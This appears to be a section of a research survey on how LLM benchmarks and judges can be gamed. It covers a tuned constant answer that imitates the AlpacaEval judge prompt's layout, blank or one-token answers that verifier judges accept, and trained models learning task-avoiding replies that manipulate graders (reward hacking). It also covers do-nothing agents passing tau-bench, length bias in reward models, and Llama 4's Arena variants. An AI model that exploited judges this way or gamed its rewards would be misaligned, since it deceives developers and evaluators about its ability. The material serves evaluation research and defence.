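The tuned constant answer clearly beat every genuine entry on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard-Auto, its 0.4-point lead was within the margin of error, and o1-mini had passed it by mid-November. The experiment measured Arena-Hard-Auto's ordinary win rate, not its style-controlled score, but style control probably wouldn't have stopped the cheat because the constant answer was short.

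Asking the judge for a high grade did not work. The researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive answers. Some included a claim to meet every criterion, and one included an instruction to the judge to pick it. The paper lists four of these answers with their scores; they won between 0.0% and 0.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 detected that they did not answer the question.

### How the answer misled the judge

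AlpacaEval's prompt gives the judge its instructions, the question and the answers as a single stream of text, with only labels to mark where each part begins and ends. The successful constant answer imitated this layout, and GPT-4 misread part of the answer as a new comparison between two identical texts. With no difference between them, its position bias led it to pick the one it read first.

Running each comparison in both orders would not have helped, because Zheng and colleagues designed the answer so that the misreading favoured it whether it appeared first or second. They also adapted it to the prompts of the other two benchmarks.

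Keeping the test questions secret would not have helped either, because the researchers tuned the answer on questions from an unrelated public collection and it still worked on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They needed only the layout of the judge's prompt, which the maintainers had published, and paid access to the judge.

### Why length control raised the score

The length correction added almost 10 points to the tuned answer's win rate and 17 points to the handmade one's. It estimates the win rate at equal length, so it raises the score of a very short answer that often wins, as if its brevity had lowered its win rate.

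A constant answer always has the same length, so the difference in length between it and the baseline answer depends only on the baseline answer's length. If the constant answer won less often against long baseline answers, whatever the reason, the formula would treat those losses as an effect of length and remove them. The maintainers' penalty on large length effects limited this adjustment but did not prevent it.

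The correction also put the constant answer in first place. By raw win rate, it would have ranked just below the best community entry, with 76.9% against 77.6%.

### Open models as judges

The handmade answer hardly worked on judges other than GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate was 2.9% with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are worse at following instructions, and so less likely to follow misleading ones.

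That explanation fits the smaller model better than the larger one. In a check against human votes, Llama 3 8B agreed with the majority 56.0% of the time, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4. Llama 3 70B nearly matched GPT-4 at 68.8%, yet it gave the constant answer the lowest win rate of all. Position bias may explain more, because the attack relied on GPT-4's preference for the first answer and Llama 3 70B strongly preferred the last.

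The protection disappeared once the researchers tuned the answer against each Llama model, raising the win rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. An answer that defeats one judge may fail on another, but an attacker who can query the new judge can adapt the answer to it.

### Two defences

Zheng and colleagues tested whether maintainers could protect a benchmark by keeping the judge's real prompt private and publishing only reworded versions. They had ChatGPT write four rewordings, tuned a constant answer on those, then tested it on the official prompt. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the answer won 92.1% of the time, only about three points less than when it was tuned on the official prompt. Rewording may leave a prompt's layout much the same, and the answer imitated the layout. The researchers did not test a prompt with a secret layout.

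The other defence was a filter for improbable text. Strings produced by automated tuning often look like gibberish, so the researchers used GPT-2, a small language model, to measure how improbable each short stretch of an answer was. They set the limit at the most improbable passage in any of the baseline answers, which came from GPT-4 Turbo. A stricter limit would have caught more cheating but also rejected some of those genuine answers. The handmade answer, which won 76.8% of the time, passed the filter.

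### What the experiment proves about the leaderboard

The experiment shows that an entry can score high on these benchmarks without any ability, but it is not evidence that other entries cheated. Anyone who opened this entry's files would have seen the same strange text 805 times, and a script that checks for repeated answers would also catch it.

Zheng and colleagues also attached their text to genuine answers from GPT-3.5, which would make the cheating harder to spot. After they tuned the text, the win rate rose above 90% with both Llama judges. Without it, GPT-3.5 had win rates of 48.1% with one judge and 30.5% with the other. The researchers warn that a language model could write subtler versions, but they did not try this.

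AlpacaEval's verification procedure was a weak safeguard against constant answers. Rerunning an entry confirms that the developer reported the score honestly, but a constant answer would get the same high score again and go unnoticed unless somebody read it.

The maintainers listed the program with a warning. In a public request, *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, xszheng2020 (2024) asked to add it to the leaderboard and suggested marking the entry as a test of the benchmark's security. A maintainer first assumed that the researchers had tuned the answer on AlpacaEval's own questions. He said he would not normally accept such an entry, but that it "clearly has some value" as a warning. He required that the name include the word "adversarial" and that the constant text be easy to find in the project's files, neither of which made the judge or its prompt harder to mislead. He added the entry on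 23 October 2024.

### Blank answers marked as correct

Zheng and colleagues had to imitate a prompt's layout to get a useless answer past GPT-4. Later researchers found that some judges used in training reasoning models accepted useless answers with no disguise. Developers train these models by rewarding correct answers, and they often use a language model to check whether an answer matches a known solution. The judge replies yes or no, and a yes counts as a reward.

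Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept marking it correct. The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten trivial answers that included a blank space, single punctuation marks and opening phrases. The table shows how often each judge accepted these answers, on average and for the worst combination of answer and question set.

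| Judge | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to check answers | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1 | 2.9 |

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 rejected nearly all the undisguised non-answers, probably partly because it compared each one with a real answer. A judge that checks a single answer against a solution has no competing answer to choose instead.

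The last row of the table shows Zhao and colleagues' correction. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the problem. They labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the fragments matched the ten test answers. The new judge agreed with human graders about as well as the one trained without the fragments, so it had not just learned to reject every answer. Most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen model came from the ordinary examples, which alone brought the average down from 12.6% to 1.1%, while the fragments mattered most for the worst case.

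Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the solution, worked much better on mathematics than on general reasoning. Qwen2.5 72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

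Whether the judge sees the question may also explain a conflict between two studies. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 72B with similar tricks on mathematics problems in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and reported success rates of at most 1.3% for the main types. They say they added the question to the prompt for specially trained judges, which suggests that general models such as Qwen2.5 72B did not see it. If so, both results could be right, and a judge's resistance depends heavily on its prompt.

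### Models that find the weakness in training

Huang and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. They trained a small judge to check mathematical answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed test, and used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter model. After about 450 training steps the rewards jumped, but GPT-4o's independent check of the same answers showed them getting worse. The model had learned to produce a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted.

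xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did much better. The main tricks fooled it at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a model against it, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's check. They argue that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to steer the verdict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered without reasoning, and several accepted most of the trivial answers. xVerify's training on labeled verdicts probably matters too.

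*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that an error's frequency matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger it. Random mistakes mostly slow training, but when mistakes follow a pattern, a model can learn to give mainly answers that trigger them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 94% of one model's answers became the same opening phrase.

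Their survey also shows the limits of retraining a judge on known tricks. In one set of experiments, training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing. Retraining the judge on the exploits cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse of this kind. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the drop in the average. When the researchers searched again for weaknesses, they found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, only seven studies had tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

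Training can also produce answers that score well on a public leaderboard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary requests, with rewards from a small judge model that reasons before it grades. The model learned to produce answers that avoided the task and led the judge to accept this as the right response. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-Auto v2, it won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above the far more capable Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

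The model learned these answers without anyone designing them, and it had never trained against GPT-4.1, which judged the benchmark. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to the prompt of their grading judges, because early runs had produced answers that manipulated the score. When they trained models against judges that did not reason, the models learned tricks that fooled those judges but not the stronger model used as a check. Training against the better judges, which did reason, produced more effective tricks. This result is more relevant to real leaderboards than the constant answer is, because a developer could produce such a model by accident and see only a rising score.

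### Agents that do nothing

An empty answer can also pass a benchmark without misleading a judge. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, and one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The do-nothing agent passed the tasks where an agent should refuse a request, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The benchmark checked only that the booking records stayed the same, so doing nothing counted as a correct refusal. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, did use a language model to judge some tasks, and that model accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A".

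Zhu and colleagues turned these findings into a checklist for benchmark makers, which includes showing that a judge is accurate and resists manipulation. When they applied it to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, they cut the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points. CVE-Bench's faults were loose checks for whether an attack had succeeded, so the figure doesn't measure how well the checklist protects a judge.

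Running an empty entry is an easy way to find some of these faults before a benchmark is published, but the problem has persisted. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 tasks in τ-bench's retail section, because those tasks require neither a change to the records nor a reply.

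## RewardBench and the length bias of reward models

Developers usually train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers roughly as people would. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the chatbot will learn to write longer answers, even if its developer never looks at a leaderboard. RewardBench, released in March 2024, tests reward models.

### How training passes on a bias

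Training on preferences usually has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as Chatbot Arena, but gives a strength, called the reward, to each answer instead of each chatbot. In the second stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.

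*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the effect of length through both stages, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets.

| Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average answer before and after PPO (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 to 230 | 2% |
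| Upvotes (Stack Exchange) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 to 257 | 53% |
| Generated by a model (RLCD) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 to 94 | 27% |

WebGPT's raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model trained on their choices depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs of answers. The models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length, which is an easy pattern to find in noisy votes.

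For the last column, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. The Stack Exchange share is probably higher because those answers were already close to the length limit.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of model judges preferred answers from the model trained with this formula to the starting model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% with the formula and 63% with the reward model.

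Training with the length formula did more than pad the answers. The trained model's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model led the trained model to add description instead of repeating itself. These were small models from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

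### What RewardBench tests

Developers had often tested reward models on votes from earlier training projects, but raters disagreed so often that the models could reach only 60% to 70% accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason.

Each of the 2,985 main items consists of a request, a chosen answer and a rejected one. For example, the chosen answer might be a working program and the rejected one a copy with a bug. In other items, a refusal is chosen over harmful instructions, or a relevant answer over a polished reply to a slightly different question. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and guessing gives 50%.

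The items fall into four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The overall score is a weighted average of these four section scores and a fifth, for older preference data, which counts half as much as each of the others.

Lambert and colleagues knew about length bias, so they designed the benchmark so that the chosen answers were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. A reward model therefore can't do well by favouring longer answers, but it can gain by favouring shorter ones. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that always picking the shorter answer gives 60% accuracy.

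Scores rose within months. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and ArmoRM, a reward model built on it, soon reached 89.0. The best open model not built on Llama 3 in the same table scored 81.6. On the four main sections alone, ArmoRM averaged 90.8, and by August the leading entry had 92.7. Most of the top open models scored above 95% on the Chat section, which left almost no room for improvement there.

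### Prompts that appeared in training data

RewardBench took many of its prompts from public tests, including AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and Lambert and colleagues warned that some models might have trained on them. Later in 2024, *Skywork-Reward*, the paper on a leading series of reward models, reported such an overlap in the first version of the series' own 80,000-pair training set. In that set, 5,402 prompts shared a run of at least eight words with at least one RewardBench prompt, and the overlap involved 673 of the benchmark's prompts.

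The developers said the overlap was accidental and removed the affected pairs from the subset that caused it. The cleaned set still matched 460 RewardBench prompts. They also found many matches in Preference 700K, another public training set.

It is less clear whether the overlap raised anyone's score. When the Skywork developers retrained their models on the cleaned data, the RewardBench scores went up. Training on a shared prompt also doesn't teach a model which answer is labeled as better in the benchmark, unless the training data contain similar answers with the same label.

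### Small errors in three styles

RewardBench often paired a strong model's answer with a weaker model's, so a reward model could pick the right one by recognizing the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both answers in most cases, and the wrong answer differed from the right one by a subtle error. It included each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting.

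In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a short, correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

Comparing each of three versions of the right answer with each of three versions of the wrong one gives nine results per question. Liu and colleagues group these results by which answer has the more attractive style.

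| Reward model | Right answer has the richer style (%) | Same style (%) | Wrong answer has the richer style (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| FsfairX 8B | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average but did worse than chance when the wrong answer had the richer style. FsfairX scored 83.6 on RewardBench, almost 17 points above its average here. SOLAR appears to have the opposite bias, since it did better when the right answer was plainer. A high score in the third column can therefore come either from judging content well or from a bias against long, formatted answers.

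### New prompts and four answers

In June 2025, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues published *RewardBench 2*, a second version of the benchmark. They took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked for overlap with twenty common tests. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25% of them right.

New sections test whether reward models can detect factual errors and recognise answers that follow precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Another section uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and give the correct colours similar scores.

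Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, and the best model in the paper scored 84.1. The new format is harder in itself because a model has to rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one, so the drop doesn't show that the old scores were inflated. A model that gets 90% of pairs right would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

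Some evidence suggests that developers had tuned for the first version. Scores on the two versions agreed more closely for reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves than for other developers' models. They call this a potential sign of "metric capture". But Skywork's original 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 on the new prompts, and the version trained on the cleaned data scored 75.3, so the overlap seems to have made little difference in that case.

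Researchers still use both versions of RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics*, a June 2026 paper on instructions for judges, reports results on each. It uses 500 items from RewardBench 2 to develop the instructions and tests them on most of the rest. Because the test items come from the same source as the development items, the results are weaker evidence of how the instructions would work elsewhere.

### Whether a better score means a better chatbot

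Lambert and colleagues left open whether a reward model's RewardBench score predicts the quality of a chatbot trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

Liu and colleagues compared four reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of chatbots trained using those models, on tests of mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.51). Liu and colleagues also used a different RM-Bench score for code than for the other subjects, which gave them some freedom to find a better fit.

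In a larger study, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of sixteen answers from a chatbot. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

The score was a much poorer guide to the results of PPO training. The researchers trained the same chatbot, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO training. The table shows five of the 17.

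| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.9 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, two data sets | 85.9 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, one data set | 76.2 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, one data set, trained longer | 77.0 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, preferences reversed | 21.9 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

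The Llama-based model had the highest score on both benchmarks and selected the best answers, but PPO training with it barely improved the chatbot. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the chatbot. PPO worked best when the two came from the same model family and the reward model had trained on similar prompts. Well-matched reward models produced similar results whether they scored about 50 or 68 on RewardBench 2. The benchmark can therefore rule out bad reward models by their low scores, but it doesn't identify the best one for training.

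RewardBench 2 also ranked the 17 models almost exactly as the first version did, with a correlation of 0.97. The deliberately bad models make a high correlation easier to reach. Still, for these models, the new version mainly added difficulty and fresh prompts, and a developer using the original would have made much the same choice.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang and colleagues proposed a way to correct a reward model without retraining it. They assume that r(x, y), the reward for answer y to request x, is the sum of a true reward r* and a bias b that depends only on length:

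r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y)

The method has four steps:

1. Collect a large set of answers that the reward model has already scored, and record the length of each.
2. At each length, estimate the typical reward by fitting a line to answers of similar length, with the closest counting most.
3. Refit the lines with less weight on answers whose rewards are far from the estimate, so that a few odd scores don't distort it.
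4. Subtract the typical reward for an answer's length from its actual reward, then compare the corrected rewards.

Suppose a long answer has a reward of 3.0 and a short one 2.5. If answers of those lengths typically get 2.8 and 2.0, the corrected rewards are the differences, 0.2 and 0.5, so the short answer ranks higher. Correcting the rewards of 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

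On RewardBench, the method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from a variant that first subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. With that variant, the change for individual models ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2. The character penalty alone raised accuracy by a little over two points, so the method added about one more.

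The gain is probably larger than it would be on a balanced test. Shorter answers are right more often on RewardBench, so a preference for length lowers a model's score more there. Huang and colleagues' largest gain without the character penalty was 3.14 points. They got it by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length effect, which makes the reward model slightly favour short answers.

They also used the corrected rewards for training. They took five answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B, scored them with FsfairX, and trained Llama with DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and its average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

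| Reward used | Win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | Eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 23.9 | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original | 41.8 | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| With character penalty | 50.0 | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Corrected for length | 51.4 | 1,867 | 61.9 |

The simple penalty again did almost as well as the full method. The correction recovered about two-thirds of the loss on the eight tests, and about two-fifths in a similar experiment with Gemma 2 9B. But even with corrected rewards, both models did worse on those tests after preference training than before it, while their AlpacaEval win rates rose by more than 20 points. Feuer and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between judge scores and knowledge.

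### Questions that need long answers

The method assumes that long answers are, on average, no better than short ones. Bu, Huo and colleagues object in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) to treating length the same way for every question. They argue that someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" usually wants a detailed answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one. Removing the effect of length everywhere would hurt answers to the first kind of request.

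Their remedy splits the reward into a quality score and a length score. During training, they push the length score to follow the number of tokens and the quality score to be unrelated to it. A third component reads only the request and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + weight(request) × length score

They compared this adaptive model with an ordinary reward model and two uniform corrections. One balances the training data by length, and the other, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length and uses only the quality score.

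| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with length | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs (%) | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.51 | 64.2 | 19.5 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 37.2 | 44.3 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 39.1 | 45.1 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | −0.02 | 46.6 | 30.5 |

The labels on the last two columns make them look like stronger evidence than they are. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter than the rejected one, not by what the question needed. Any model that stops favouring length will therefore make more mistakes on pairs where the longer answer was preferred. Overall accuracy is more informative. On that measure, the adaptive model scored one point higher than the ordinary one, while the uniform corrections scored three to four points lower.

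Bu and colleagues also trained chatbots with these reward models and had GPT-4o compare the answers. The chatbot trained with the adaptive version beat the one trained with the ordinary version in 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, although its answers were shorter, averaging 228 tokens compared with 261. The chatbots trained with the two uniform corrections lost more often than they won. The researchers caution that they used few data sets and that not every model learns to exploit length.

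When users state the length they want, a reward model should favour an answer that fits. Cai, Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary preference training on such requests taught reward models to check an answer's length and neglect its quality (*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, ICLR 2026).

Their method keeps the answer fixed and compares two requests. For example, they pair a 200-word answer with the original request and with a version that asks for at most 50 words, then train the reward model to score the answer higher with the original request. They also train it on the reverse case, where the answer meets an added length limit and should score higher with it. Because the answer is identical on both sides, its length alone can't decide the comparison, so the model has to learn how well the answer fits the request.

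Cai and colleagues add these comparisons to the ordinary preference data. They report that their reward models were more accurate than those produced by ODIN and other corrections, and that the resulting chatbots wrote better and shorter answers. The added examples teach the reward model about stated length limits, but most users don't give one. For a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five", the model still has to infer the right length from people's choices.

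## Llama 4 and the private testing of model variants

Style control changes how Arena turns votes into scores, but it can't help when the model people voted on differs from the one they can use. This happened in April 2025 with Llama 4, a family of open models from Meta. The incident also drew attention to private testing, in which a developer puts unreleased variants of a model on Arena under hidden names and sees their scores before deciding what to release.

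### Maverick's two ranks

Meta released Llama 4 in early April. In the announcement, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Meta praised one of the models, Maverick, for its performance relative to its cost and reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick in second place, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

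The Maverick that people could download was a different version from the one that scored 1417. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that several testers found Maverick performed noticeably differently elsewhere, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. Meta's announcement contained the word "experimental", so the difference was not completely hidden, but a reader could easily take 1417 as the score of the downloadable version.

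LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and promising to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that it was updating its rules. By 12 April the downloadable version was on the leaderboard, ranked 32nd according to The Decoder.

Heise points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customized versions. But the policy LMSYS (2024) had published a year earlier limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could download or use through an API or a service. Unless Meta offered the experimental version in one of these ways, Arena broke its own rules by listing it.

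The released Maverick was a respectable model but not a leading one. Epoch AI's profile *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th on an index of many benchmarks, out of the 101 models the research group tracked at the time.

### What the voters had preferred

The published battles let people read the winning answers. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed them in his newsletter, thezvi. One reader called them examples of what goes wrong with any benchmark based on human preference, and gave a recipe for winning on Arena in 2025 that began "Start by praising the user."

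*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports replies from Meta's private variants that give a similar impression. The researchers asked anonymous models on the site which model they were and who had trained them. A variant with the code name kronus answered "Llama, trained by Meta." Another, spider, opened with "Very direct and refreshing!", named itself and its maker, added "That's it", and then continued for about 70 more words, likening Meta's staff to teachers and mentors. Spider explained the name LLaMA as "Large Language Model Application" in one reply and "Large Language Model Meta AI" in another. It may not have been the version Meta advertised, but its replies have the length and praise that readers noticed in the winning answers.

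With style control, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, according to The Decoder. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference. Tone may explain some of the rest, although Chen and colleagues found that it generally had little effect on votes. The experimental version may also have been better at conversation in ways users would value.

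### Counting the hidden variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the end of April. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. They had noticed that Arena showed Cohere's Aya Expanse less often than commercial rivals. When they asked Arena's staff about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several model variants.

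The researchers combined public vote records, the leaderboard's history and data from Cohere's own models. These covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena leaves private variants out of its published data, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves.

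The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard, and none from academic labs. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, Meta had 43. The researchers suspect that the practice was older. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a ChatGPT model on the 20th, and a newer Gemini model on the 21st. They think it unlikely that Google could top the leaderboard twice in about a week without testing several variants at once.

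A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence of its origin. Arena's experimental routers, which forward each request to whichever model seems best suited to it, identified themselves as ChatGPT or a Google model, and the researchers had to reassign them. The data were also collected during the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta's total may be unusually high. But private testing was certainly common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

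### Unequal shares of the votes

Arena has to send each visitor's request to the models in the battle, so developers that run their own models can collect every request those models receive. When another company hosts a model, its developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.8%. Private variants increase a developer's share. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

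Part of the inequality came from how often Arena chose each model. On their busiest days, the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in 34% of battles, compared with 22% for xAI's, 18% for Meta's and 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup. Each figure is the highest of a model's daily estimates, some of which were based on little more than 100 battles. Chance therefore inflates the figures, especially for developers with many models, but not enough to explain a tenfold difference.

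Arena also stopped showing many models. The researchers found 205 of the 243 public models inactive or nearly so, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena removed 89% of open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. These rates differ less than the paper's language suggests.

Removing a model can distort its rank if visitors' requests later change. The Bradley-Terry method can compare two models that were never matched directly, through opponents they have in common, but only if conditions stay similar. On Arena, the share of requests in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was removed before the increase would keep a score that gave almost no weight to that ability.

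The researchers demonstrated the problem by simulating four models on two kinds of task, with the mix of tasks changing halfway through. Removing one model at that point produced a different final ranking from keeping all four. The simulated models had very uneven abilities (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the simulation shows that such errors are possible but not how large they were on Arena.

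### Training on Arena conversations

The researchers then tested how much a developer could gain from Arena data. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of time, each with a different share of Arena conversations in its training data. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard-Auto's 500 prompts, and used MMLU to check general knowledge.

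| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain the paper's summary gives as 112%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* presents the lack of gain on MMLU as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned the patterns of one test instead of a general skill.

The experiment is weak evidence for that interpretation. The Arena conversations replaced a mixture that included multilingual text, mathematics and code, so the model could be expected to improve at chat and not on a multiple-choice exam. MMLU scores also fell less with 70% Arena data than with 30%, which doesn't fit the idea that more Arena data steadily raises preference scores at the expense of knowledge. And, as LMArena objected, a model judged the responses instead of Arena's voters. The experiment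 does show that Arena conversations are valuable for training, so unequal access to them matters.

Recent conversations may be especially useful because some visitor requests recur. Of the requests Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting near-duplicates.

### What the best of many scores is worth

Suppose a developer tests several variants that voters like equally well. Their scores will still differ, because each comes from a limited number of votes. For a model facing equally strong rivals, with no ties, the typical error in Arena points is roughly

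error ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

With 1,200 votes, the error is about 10 points, and with 3,000 votes it is about 6. If the developer releases the highest-scoring variant, its score is probably too high, because that variant was likely lucky. The table gives the average excess when every variant is equally good and the error is 10 points.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score (points) |
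|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

The excess grows quickly at first and then levels off. Twenty points would raise a model's predicted share of votes against an equal rival only from 50% to 53%, but can change its rank on a crowded leaderboard. In March 2025 the researchers submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

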